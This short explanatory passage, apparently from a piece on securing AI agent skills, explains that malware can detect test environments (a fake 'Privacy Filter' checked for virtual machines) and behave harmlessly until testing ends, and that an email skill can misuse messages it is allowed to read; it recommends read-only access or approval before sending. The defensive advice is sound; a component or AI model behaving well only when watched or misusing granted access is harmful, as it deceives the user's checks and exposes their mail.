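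Keeping a component isolated during ordinary use is more reliable than testing it in isolation and then running it normally, because malware that detects the test can behave harmlessly until it is over. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter, for example, looked for signs of a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used for such tests. But an email skill needs access to the user's mailbox, and isolation cannot stop it from misusing the messages it is allowed to read. The user can give it read-only access, or require approval before it sends anything.
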